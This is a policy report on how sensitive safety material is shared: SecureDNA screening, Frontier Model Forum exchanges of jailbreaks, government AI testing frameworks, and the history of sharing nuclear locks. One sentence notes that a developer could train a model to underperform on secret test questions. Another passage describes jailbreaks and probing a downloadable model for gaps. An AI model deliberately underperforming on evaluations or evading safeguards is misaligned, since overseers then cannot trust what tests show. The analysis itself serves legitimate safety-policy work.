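SecureDNA belongs to a Swiss foundation, which launched it in late 2022 and offers it free. A supplier can use it to check whether an order matches the list without revealing the order to the database or seeing the list.

A simple approach would be to scramble both the order and the database entries with a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same output for the same input and has no practical way to be reversed. The supplier would send scrambled pieces of the order, and the database would check for identical scrambled entries. But because the pieces are short, anyone who knows the function can scramble guesses until an output matches. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key to the calculation and keeps it from both the supplier and the database. Separate computers called keyservers hold the key and limit how many pieces anyone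 can scramble in a given time.

Baum and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. **Cut the order into pieces.** The supplier's software divides the sequence into overlapping pieces of 30 or 42 letters and also translates it into protein pieces of 20 amino acids. An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 overlapping pieces of 30 letters.
2. **Disguise each piece.** The software turns a piece x into a mathematical object M(x), raises it to a random power β, and sends the result, M(x)^β, to the keyservers. Because β is random, they cannot tell what x was.
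3. **Apply the key.** Each keyserver holds a share of the key k and uses it on the disguised piece. The software multiplies the replies together to get M(x)^(βk).
4. **Remove the disguise.** The software cancels β, which leaves M(x)^k. It has now scrambled the piece with a key it never saw.
5. **Compare.** The database holds M(d)^k for every hazardous piece d. If x is the same as d, the two results are identical.
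6. **Answer.** The database replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated certificate of how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list. A commercial supplier can treat the answer as advice, but a benchtop machine has to obey it.

An example with small numbers shows why the disguise can be removed completely. Every result is the remainder after division by 23. Suppose M(x) is 3, the key is 7, and two keyservers hold shares that contribute 4 and 3 to the key.

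| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier disguises the piece with β = 4 | 3⁴ = 81 | 12 |
| The first keyserver applies its share | 12⁴ = 20,736 | 13 |
| The second keyserver applies its share | 12³ = 1,728 | 3 |
| The supplier combines the replies | 13 × 3 = 39 | 16 |
| The supplier removes the disguise by cubing | 16³ = 4,096 | 2 |

Applying the key directly gives the same answer, since 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2. Cubing undoes the fourth power because powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps, and 4 × 3 is one more than 11. The keyservers received only 12, and the supplier never received the key, 7. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trying every possibility, so the real system uses numbers far too large for that.

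The shares come from Shamir secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is another point on that line. Any two shares determine the key, but one alone reveals nothing about it. By using a curve instead of a line, the operators can require any three of five keyservers to cooperate. Two can then fail without stopping the service, and a thief who breaks into two learns nothing about the key. The keyservers also replace their shares regularly, so the thief would have to break into three of them between replacements.

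Curators, who compile the list, add new entries to the database in much the same way. They run each hazardous piece through the keyservers and send the database only the scrambled result. The developers hope eventually to add threats known only to the scientist who noticed them and one approved curator.

In the 2024 version, however, every hazard in the database was public, and the supplier could see which one an order had matched. The system therefore protected customers' orders more than dangerous knowledge. Sherman and colleagues had the impression that the developers cared most about the privacy of orders, because suppliers would not adopt the system without it.

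### Costs, false alarms and trust

The computing is cheap. The prototype could screen 10 billion base pairs a year and cost about $8,000 a year to run. Baum and colleagues estimated that a one-time purchase of $50,000 in hardware for the keyservers and database would be enough to screen all the DNA that the world's suppliers were likely to make over the next five years. A very large supplier would need three desktop computers at $2,000 each, and a benchtop machine could use a $50 computer. These figures leave out the wages of the people who follow the scientific literature and update the list.

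The developers also ran the system on past orders from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, totaling more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces, or 67 million base pairs. The system would have denied 0.41% of the genes. The developers reported no random false alarms, because every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it had matched.

Whether that means there were no false alarms depends on how a false alarm is defined. The developers report that about 38% of the denied genes came from relatives of listed viruses. Nearly all of those relatives can cause disease in people or animals, so the developers thought a laboratory working with them should already have permission. A scientist whose order was refused might disagree, particularly if no law regulates the virus. The test also measured only how often the system stops legitimate orders. The developers tested separately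 whether it catches hazards, but an outside body such as NIST would be a more convincing judge of that.

Despite its cryptography, SecureDNA depends on people and organisations behaving properly. The curator knows the entries. If enough keyservers collude, they can use the key to work out both the orders and the list. Sherman and colleagues call the foundation the single root of trust, since it issues the certificates that the system's parts use to recognise one another and releases the software they all run. Their review found a weakness in how the parts verified each other's identity, which the developers have since fixed. Like any screening system, SecureDNA also cannot stop a supplier that doesn't use it.

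A US agency that wanted to add CUI entries would face further obstacles. The curator would have to be an authorised recipient, and a NOFORN marking or export controls could rule out the foundation's foreign staff. The foundation may not want the entries anyway, because its developers took no government money so that they could stay internationally neutral. The agency could avoid both problems by running its own version with an American curator. The scrambled database would then be much easier to share than the list, since nobody could read an entry from it without the key. The agency should still state in writing whether it regards the scrambled entries as CUI.

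NSTM-6 adds a complication by requiring verified screeners to report flagged orders to the authorities. A database operator who never sees an order can report that it matched a certain hazard, but the supplier would have to provide the rest of the sequence and the customer's name.

### Access in tiers

Some scientists have good reasons to order dangerous DNA, for example to develop a vaccine. SecureDNA gives them an exemption token, a digital permit that makes the database ignore particular hazards for a particular customer. The scientist requests the token, and the institution's biosafety officer approves and signs it. To use it, the scientist needs a physical security key, which costs $20 to $30, or a one-time code. Each time someone uses a token to order a listed hazard, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

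The tokens come in tiers. A basic influenza A token covers ordinary strains, but a scientist who needs sequences unique to the 1918 pandemic strain has to get a separate one. This limits paperwork for most flu researchers and puts the closest checks on the few who need the most dangerous material. It also places a heavy burden on biosafety officers, who may know the applicant personally and be reluctant to refuse a senior colleague.

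Research data can require the same treatment, because the detailed results that developers need to improve screening software could also help an attacker. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues on whether screening software could recognise harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The team, which included people from Microsoft, a DNA supplier and an international biosecurity organisation, tested the software with four commercial DNA suppliers and developed updates that greatly improved its performance, according to *The Paraphrase Project*. Microsoft says the work also led to a modified approach to peer review.

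The bird flu papers of 2011 posed a similar problem, and the government had no system ready for sharing the details with selected readers. With tiered access, a custodian sets up such a system in advance. Anyone can read the paper and its conclusions, developers of screening tools can apply for test data, and only a few applicants with a specific need receive the most sensitive files. The custodian has to check who the applicants are, why they want the data and whether they can protect it.

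If a company is the custodian of the data, it might be slow to approve a competitor's access. A university or non-profit would be more neutral but could run out of money, so it needs a successor to take over the files. The custodian should also have a procedure for releasing data that no longer pose a risk. Otherwise the restrictions may last for decades because nobody has the job of lifting them.

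### How broad the definition should be

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) recommended that the government expand its definition of a sequence of concern within 18 months. The definition is based on lists of regulated organisms, and the expanded version would cover sequences that are themselves hazardous. The main argument is that an attacker can use a harmful gene whether or not it comes from a regulated organism. AI strengthens this argument because it can help design sequences that are increasingly unlike anything in nature.

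Suppliers have to pay staff to review the extra alarms. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told KBIA that when an order is a near match, a highly paid employee has to work out what the sequence is and whether the customer may order it. These reviews aren't getting cheaper as the price of making genes falls.

Suppose a supplier receives 5,000 orders a day and spends half an hour on each one it flags. A narrow definition that flags 0.2% of orders would produce ten flags and five hours of work a day. A broad one that flags 2% would produce 100 flags and 50 hours of work, which would take more than six full-time specialists. If one order in ten million is dangerous, one would arrive about every five and a half years. By then the specialists would have cleared some 200,000 harmless orders, and they might well clear the dangerous one out of habit.

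Screening tools already disagree about borderline cases. In the comparison of tools on a NIST test set, one tool flagged a fragment that NIST had labelled harmless. The fragment came from a virus that infects only bacteria, but a stretch of 63 base pairs resembled part of the chikungunya virus. The flag was a mistake under a narrow definition of what should be flagged, though it might count as merely strict under a broader one.

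A supplier could refuse orders that match a short list of well-understood hazards, and use a longer list of suspected hazards only to decide which customers to ask for more information. SecureDNA's "alert" answer works roughly like this. In the test on past orders, about half of the genes that matched a hazard, excluding sequences in common laboratory use, would have produced an alert and gone ahead.

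### Whether attackers should know who screens

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) presents a DNA security strategy with four goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, and legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily. The fourth goal is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that an attacker should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

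The first two goals show how ambiguity helps catch attackers. If 80% of suppliers screen and each of those has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught on the first attempt. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid that risk. Under NSTM-6, a flagged order can also lead to a report to the FBI, so choosing the wrong supplier once may end the attacker's plan.

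But secrecy about the rules creates problems for suppliers. Vague definitions leave them to decide for themselves what counts as a sequence of concern, according to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*. They may break the rules if they judge too loosely or lose customers if they judge too strictly. The late guidance before October 13 left suppliers in this position. Gammack's complaint about the honour system leads to the same demand for clear national standards and real consequences.

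Suppliers can have clear duties without a public list of hazards. NIST could publish how often a screener must catch hazards, how many false alarms it may raise and how quickly a supplier must report a flagged order, while keeping its test sequences secret. If a screener failed, NIST could privately disclose what it had missed and allow time for corrections before removing its verification.

NSTM-6 makes it harder to keep attackers unsure about individual suppliers. Buyers need the public list of Adherent Suppliers to comply, but the list could also help attackers narrow their search. HHS could hardly share the list with thousands of laboratories and keep it secret. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove the problem, because every legal supplier would be on the list.

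If the system refuses an order because of a secret entry, the supplier can't tell the scientist why, and the scientist doesn't know which exemption to request. NIST could appoint a small group of cleared biologists to hear appeals. They could approve the order or refuse it without giving the reason, and they could tell NIST when an entry keeps blocking legitimate research.

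## Passing safety material on to competing laboratories

DNA suppliers can all check orders against one database, but AI companies mostly build their own filters. If one chatbot refuses to answer a weapon builder's question, the builder can ask a competitor's chatbot a minute later.

Suppose 20 companies sell equally good chatbots, each attacker picks one at random, and only one company has a filter. If that filter catches 95% of the attackers who come to it, it stops 4.75% of attackers overall. Improving it to 99% would raise that to 4.95%, while giving the original filter to one rival would raise it to 9.5%. But the company that built the filter has little commercial reason to share it, and may not be allowed to.

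### What stands in the way

The government's terms may forbid a company from passing a list to a competing laboratory. If the list is marked DL ONLY, the company can't share it with a rival until the agency adds the rival to the dissemination list. Without such a marking, a holder may share CUI with someone whose access furthers a lawful government purpose. The company would have to judge whether a competitor's access meets that test, and a careful lawyer would ask the agency first.

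Competition law is another worry. Rivals may not fix prices or divide up customers, and a joint decision to turn certain customers away can look like a boycott. Warning signs for weapons work don't involve prices, but a meeting about filters could drift into discussing which business customers want exemptions and what they pay. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had volunteered to an agency. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI companies support, so he was speaking for those who would benefit from the guidance.

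Companies also have secrets of their own. A filter's test results show how often it fails, and a collection of successful attacks on a chatbot shows where it is weak. A rival could use either in a sales pitch. Sharing may also have legal consequences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, warns against rules under which telling others about a problem accidentally triggers a duty to report it to a regulator. Such rules might discourage companies from sharing.

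These obstacles don't apply equally to everything a company might share.

| Material | Does sharing it require the government's agreement? | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| **The government's list** | Yes, if its marking limits the recipients | The rival must protect it, and some foreign staff may need an export licence |
| **Test questions written from the list** | Probably, if a reader could learn an entry from them | They show what the company's filter looks for |
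| **The finished filter** | Depends on whether the filter is CUI | It may be a trade secret, and may work badly with another chatbot |
| **Attacks that the company's own testers discovered** | No, unless they contain government information | They expose the company's weaknesses |
| **Harmless questions for measuring false alarms** | No, if they come from public sources | Few |

The harmless questions are the easiest to share. They would have helped with the nuclear filter, which flagged people who were discussing the news.

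### The Frontier Model Forum's channel

The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are poisoned training data and "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
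- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be responsible and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A government list of warning signs doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because it describes what users ask rather than a model's flaws or abilities.

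In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", questions about biology or hacking that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. This guidance and test data are the closest the channel has come to a risk-indicator list.

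The Forum reported that the exchanges had supported its members' efforts to make their models safer, but it did not give an example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. It also did not say how many exchanges there had been, so outsiders can't tell how often members use the channel. The agreement shows that competition law and trade secrets do not completely prevent such sharing, since six large rivals found terms their lawyers could accept. Meserole's request for guidance four months later suggests that the lawyers still wanted more certainty.

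The Frontier Model Forum planned to test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of leading AI models, which it did not name. It also wanted to share tools that would help a wider group but are too sensitive to publish. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum will release material from its nuclear work only after experts have reviewed it, partly because publishing can draw attackers' attention to an idea they had overlooked.

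Material that members write themselves is not CUI, so they can share it on their own terms, but it could easily get mixed with CUI. An engineer who adds questions based on a government list to a shared collection might send CUI to five other companies at once. Each member should therefore record where its contributions came from.

### Working around nuclear secrecy

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops for experts on AI and nuclear security. The Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) reports that the experts considered secrecy a significant barrier for AI developers. Without realistic information about threats and weak points, developers struggle to work out how a model might contribute to harm, design tests for dangerous abilities, and decide how much risk is too much.

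The Forum responded by working "upstream" of weapons development, on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. It reasoned that an attacker's main difficulty is getting suitable material, not knowledge. An AI model might help an attacker by combining scattered public information about a site, planning the attack, or writing convincing messages to deceive the staff.

This only partly avoids the problem of secrecy. Information about a site's guards and weak points is often sensitive or classified too, as the Forum acknowledged, and in the United States some of it would be unclassified controlled nuclear information. But testers could write ordinary-looking documents about a fictional power station, hide a weakness in them, and see whether a model finds it. The Forum hopes to develop tests that use no sensitive or classified information, and this would be one way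 to do it.

The upstream approach is less useful for building a filter, because a question about guard shifts at a nuclear plant looks much like one about guard shifts at an airport. The experts also found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful apart from the threat to a facility. Companies that want to recognise weapon design questions would still need a list like the NNSA's.

### What the government gives back

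The government has its own channels to developers, including one through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that tests companies' models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that these three companies entered agreements in May 2026. CAISI has also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements also allow classified testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2024 agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests.

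The executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up another channel for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which of them count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Agencies are to share the results of their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

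CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* noted that earlier drafts allowed 90 days. The shorter period delays new products less, but it also gives specialists less time to rewrite a secret finding so that an uncleared engineer can read it. The Department of Energy can take 90 days just to decide whether new nuclear information is classified. The order doesn't cover nuclear risks, but if agencies tested for them on its timetable, a company might release its model before it could read the warning.

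Three days after the order, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). In it, he told the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, by October 3. The government might share intelligence about threats, test models jointly with the companies, or help them vet staff.

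These partnerships are meant to protect American AI from theft and attack. They are a natural way to warn a company that a foreign group is trying to copy its model, but less obviously a way to give it a list of questions that suggest weapons work. Joint testing could still produce such a list, as the NNSA's testing of Claude did.

NSPM-11 also affects companies in a dispute with the government. It directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company should be able to disable a system the armed forces depend on. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. A company could therefore lose most of its government business and still receive warnings. A list shared with the company under a memorandum rather than a contract would presumably not need an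 exception.

Neither the order nor the memorandum sets the level at which findings should reach developers. Suppose a test shows that a model is unusually good at breaking into a certain type of office router. The agency could give the company:

- a verdict that the model is covered, which reveals only that its hacking abilities are above the threshold;
- a CUI summary that mentions routers, which engineers could use to improve a filter;
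- a classified report with the successful attack, which only cleared employees could read.

The summary would probably help most, but someone at the agency has to write it and get it reviewed. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called it "egregious" to classify the details of the system, given that most laboratory staff have no clearance. The criticism is fair for rules that companies must follow, but weaker for the test questions, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them.

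### The undisclosed framework

The government finished the early access framework around the start of August and did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the national security law publication Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or even who had access to it.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government reached an agreement with it in September but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of the 30 withheld records, which include a seven-page framework dated July 31 and 28 messages to AI companies identifying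 the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The government relied partly on the exemption for classified information for both the framework and the messages, so some of what it sends to developers may also be classified. It also cited Exemption 3, which requires a statute, and named the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as the statute. If the courts accept that argument, an agency might use the act to protect a list of warning signs for hacking. A list about pathogens would probably need a different law.

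A developer outside the arrangement can't find out what it would have to do to join. Conner had raised another concern in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that without public rules, the administration could secretly give early access to one political party and deny it to the other. He offered this as a hypothetical and had no evidence that it had happened.

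He also doubted that the framework was voluntary. On June 12, ten days after the order ruled out mandatory licensing, the Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), first published by CNBC. Even so, a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main products for 19 days may hesitate to show the government its own model's most dangerous abilities.

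The government could publish more without revealing its tests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the framework with export controls, which have long had public thresholds, such as the strength of an encryption program, but classified methods of assessment. Some of the framework may need to stay secret, because a developer might design a model to stay just below a published threshold, and publishing the names of trusted partners would help attackers choose targets. Neither reason applies to the conditions for becoming a partner, the security that partners must have, or the way to appeal a refusal.

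Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under the same order, has a similar problem. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) said it was unclear how companies would join or how the clearinghouse would protect what they sent. In American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said the biggest risk was sharing sensitive flaws without knowing who would see them and what those people could do with them. AI companies are likely to have the same concern about sending the government their jailbreaks.

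### Microsoft's advance warnings

Microsoft's experience shows how sharing with many companies can go wrong. Since 2008, its Active Protections Program has given security companies technical details of flaws in its software before the public gets them, so they can protect customers sooner. The details sometimes included sample code for exploiting the flaw, according to CryptoRank's *Microsoft investigates SharePoint exploit*. Members sign a nondisclosure agreement, and about a decade before 2025 Microsoft expelled the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech for breaking it.

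In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a competition in Berlin. Attackers began probing SharePoint servers on July 7, hours after some members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) had received details of the flaw, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Dozens of government agencies and companies were hacked. Microsoft blamed two groups with links to China and a third attacker based there, and investigated whether the details had leaked from the programme, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

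The leak was only suspected. The security researcher Dustin Childs thought someone in the programme had most likely used the information, and the timing supports this. But the attackers could also have found the flaw themselves.

Microsoft acted before the facts were certain, announcing on August 20 that it would limit Chinese companies' access to the programme (FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025)). Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would get a general written description instead of exploit code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025). A nondisclosure agreement is little use against such a requirement, because a company can't promise to withhold what its country's law obliges it to hand over.

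The programme's history doesn't give a leak rate for the earlier model of N recipients, because the SharePoint leak is unproven and nobody knows how many other leaks went unnoticed. A leaked list of weapon warning signs would be even harder to notice than a leaked software flaw. Attackers who learn of a flaw tend to use it quickly, and their attacks reveal the leak, but someone who learns which questions to avoid stops triggering the filter.

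The harm would also last longer, because there is no fix for customers to install. But exploit code is almost ready to use, whereas someone building a weapon from a list entry would still have most of the work to do.

Microsoft's remedy could work for a list. An agency could keep a doubtful recipient but give it only the general entries, such as the topic and relation levels of the Alder lock list, and leave out exact values. The recipient's filter would then raise more false alarms, but its users would have some protection.

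### Developers outside the channels

Even the largest American developers don't all have the same access. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Forum and have testing agreements with CAISI. xAI has an agreement but is not a Forum member, while Amazon and Meta are members but were not among the companies in CAISI's May announcement.

Small developers are further from getting the list. The Forum's trial with outsiders is due to start with other leading companies, and a start-up with 20 employees may not be able to afford the security that CUI requires. This matters more if the start-up has trained a capable model of its own, because attackers could then use a chatbot that doesn't filter with the list. If its product instead sends every question to a large company's model, that company can run the filter.

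Academic groups could contribute by finding better ways to build and test filters. The June order mentions researchers among those who may receive assessments, but does not specify which ones. A university group may not want a controlled list anyway, because having one would restrict who could work on the project and what they could publish. The group could develop its method on an invented subject like the Alder lock, publish the results, and leave companies to apply the method to the real list.

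Downloadable models are a harder problem because a filter is a separate program, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. The developer could instead use the list to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The Forum considers this approach promising but says its effectiveness is an open research question. Removing the material could also reveal the list. If a model can explain every step of a process except two, anyone who downloads it can keep asking questions until they find the gap. Removing whole topics would hide the important entries better, but would make the model less useful to students and scientists.

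Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a more powerful one, adds to the difficulty. Meserole told Congress that this transfers the original's abilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its developer releases it openly. Even if a list reached every major company, attackers could therefore still use the models they can download. Sharing the list remains worthwhile as long as the companies' own models can help a weapon builder more than the downloadable ones can.

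### Rules for admission

Whoever shares a list needs a rule for deciding which developers receive it. These are three common ones:

| Rule | How a developer qualifies | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Joins an organisation such as the Forum | Members know each other and have already agreed on terms | Capable developers outside the organisation go without |
| **Vetting** | The agency investigates the developer's owners, staff and legal obligations | Can detect a recipient that might pass the list to a foreign government | Slow, and open to favouritism if the criteria are secret |
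| **Proof of security** | Shows that it meets a published standard, such as NIST's for CUI | Any developer can find out what it has to do | Costs a small company a lot, and doesn't show what it intends to do with the list |

Microsoft's case suggests that technical security alone is not enough. If a member of the programme did leak the SharePoint details, weak computer security may not have been the cause. A company can pass every technical check and still have an employee who sells the list, or a government that demands it. Vetting addresses that risk better, but it gives the agency more discretion, and the secret choice of trusted partners shows how quickly discretion creates suspicion.

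For a risk-indicator list, a published security standard followed by limited vetting would probably work best. The agency would check what the standard doesn't cover, such as who owns the company and which laws could force it to disclose the list. It would also have to consider whether the company's model is capable enough to need the list, since sharing it unnecessarily adds a risk of a leak without protecting anyone.

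A developer that can't meet the standard could use a hosted check, sending suspicious conversations to a protected server that would return a verdict without revealing the entries. As with the query servers for DNA orders, the operator would see some customers' private text. Small developers might accept that more readily from a neutral operator than from a large competitor.

Admission decisions raise the same concern. If existing members voted on newcomers, they could deny a rival a safeguard that business customers expect, which competition law exists partly to prevent. The agency should decide itself, using published criteria, and tell rejected developers what to change before they reapply.

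## Sharing safety technology with other governments

A filter in one country does little to stop an attacker who can use a chatbot or DNA supplier in another. A government may therefore want to share its safety knowledge with other governments, including rivals. Since the 1960s, the United States has faced the choice of whether to share its technology for locking nuclear weapons.

### Permissive action links

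A permissive action link (PAL) stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without a code. The earliest PALs were little more than locks on a weapon's control and firing systems. Some American models used a single four-digit code, so a thief with enough time could try all 10,000 possibilities. Later designs added encryption and mechanisms that disable the weapon if someone tampers with it.

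A PAL guards against theft and against officers who act without orders. It does not stop a government that holds the codes from using the weapon deliberately. Giving a rival PALs therefore does little to protect a country from a planned attack, but it lowers the chance that a thief or a rebellious officer will destroy one of the country's cities or start a war.

Four American officers made a broader case for such help in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996). They proposed that the United States consider helping new nuclear states keep their weapons safe. They cited an aircraft crash in North Carolina that triggered five of the six devices needed for a nuclear explosion, and argued that other countries need not repeat such close calls. The crash is a better argument for sharing safety design and procedures than for sharing PALs, because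 nobody was trying to use the weapon without permission.

The officers expected three objections: that the help would encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, that it might break laws or treaties, and that it could reveal American secrets. They replied that the United States had overcome all three before. The first objection is still hard to dismiss, because a government considering building a bomb might count on receiving help afterwards. A rival that trusts its locks might also spread its weapons among more bases, giving thieves more targets.

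### Four countries, four decisions

| Country | What the United States shared | Form | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, 1960s** | The purpose and basic design of PALs | General descriptions | Details of American weapons stayed classified |
| **France, from 1972** | The principles of PALs, and safety procedures | Secret talks | No Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data |
| **China, 1990s** | Nothing about PALs | None | Officials feared revealing how American warheads worked |
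| **Pakistan, after 2001** | Help with guarding weapons and nuclear material | Equipment and training | No PALs, partly for legal reasons |

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Part of the disclosure came in a public speech on arms control in December 1962, when John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks. The speech could not include classified details, so Soviet engineers who read it learned what the locks were for but still had to design their own. It is less clear how much they learned through other channels.

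In March 1971 President Richard Nixon approved limited help for France's nuclear forces, including talks on safety. American officials were receptive partly because they would learn more about the French arsenal from the talks, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. They first had to persuade Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Most members supported the exchange, but Senator Stuart Symington did not, according to the archive's summary of the 1971 *Memorandum from Theodore L Eliot Jr. to Henry A. Kissinger*.

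Rogers (1971), in *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*, relayed the terms in November 1971, which barred the American side from sharing Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. Formerly Restricted Data includes information on how to store weapons and keep them safe, so the specialists could explain the principles of PALs but not the details. One document from December 1971 suggests a loophole that would have allowed some of the forbidden details to be shared.

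The talks began in June 1972, seven months after the cable. The two governments had agreed not to tell third parties, but the Americans kept the British informed. A government that shares a list of warning signs should expect that its partner may pass it to others, and should name the permitted recipients in the agreement.

**China.** In the 1990s China asked for help with PALs. The Clinton administration refused because it thought the answers would reveal too much about American weapon design. But Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries worked together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security. American and Chinese weapons laboratories also began exchanges in the mid-1990s. These ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

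**Pakistan.** After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons and nuclear material. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment, but not permissive action links (PALs). American officials saw legal obstacles to supplying PALs, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

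### Negative guidance

In the declassified documents, "negative guidance" concerns the design of warheads, a more dangerous subject than PALs. Popular accounts often claim instead that the United States used it to help France with PALs, with American specialists telling the French only when an approach was wrong.

In August 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for this kind of advice on the trigger of a French warhead. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought the United States could criticise French work without Congress's consent, apparently because it would not be giving the French design information directly. Burr (2011), in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*, compares the method to a game of twenty questions.

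The Defense Department was less sure it was legal. Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, sent him the record of a meeting on September 24 between Galley and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger (Scowcroft, *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1973). Schlesinger read out a passage of the Atomic Energy Act. Before officials could share Restricted Data with an ally, the President had to determine that doing so posed no unreasonable risk and that the ally was contributing substantially to the common defence. Schlesinger thought negative guidance could probably avoid the problem but called it "a delicate matter". Scowcroft noted that the department was reluctant to go ahead without a formal decision by the President.

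The worry was reasonable, because a series of negative answers can reveal as much as a positive one. Galley told Schlesinger that France most needed help choosing among three approaches to the first stage of a warhead. If the three were equally promising and France tried them one at a time, it would waste one attempt on average before finding the right one. American specialists would identify the right approach by ruling out the other two, without describing it.

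Each additional yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possibilities the method can distinguish, so n answers can distinguish 2^n. In the invented case of the Alder lock, suppose a foreign government knows that the lock fails below some whole number of degrees between 0°C and −31°C, which leaves 32 possible thresholds. By asking each time whether the threshold lies in the colder half of the remaining range, the government could find it with five answers. Twenty answers could identify one possibility among more than a million.

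Negative guidance also requires the recipient to reveal its own work. Galley said France would show all its atomic data in return for the advice. Few rivals would accept that, so the method suits allies better.

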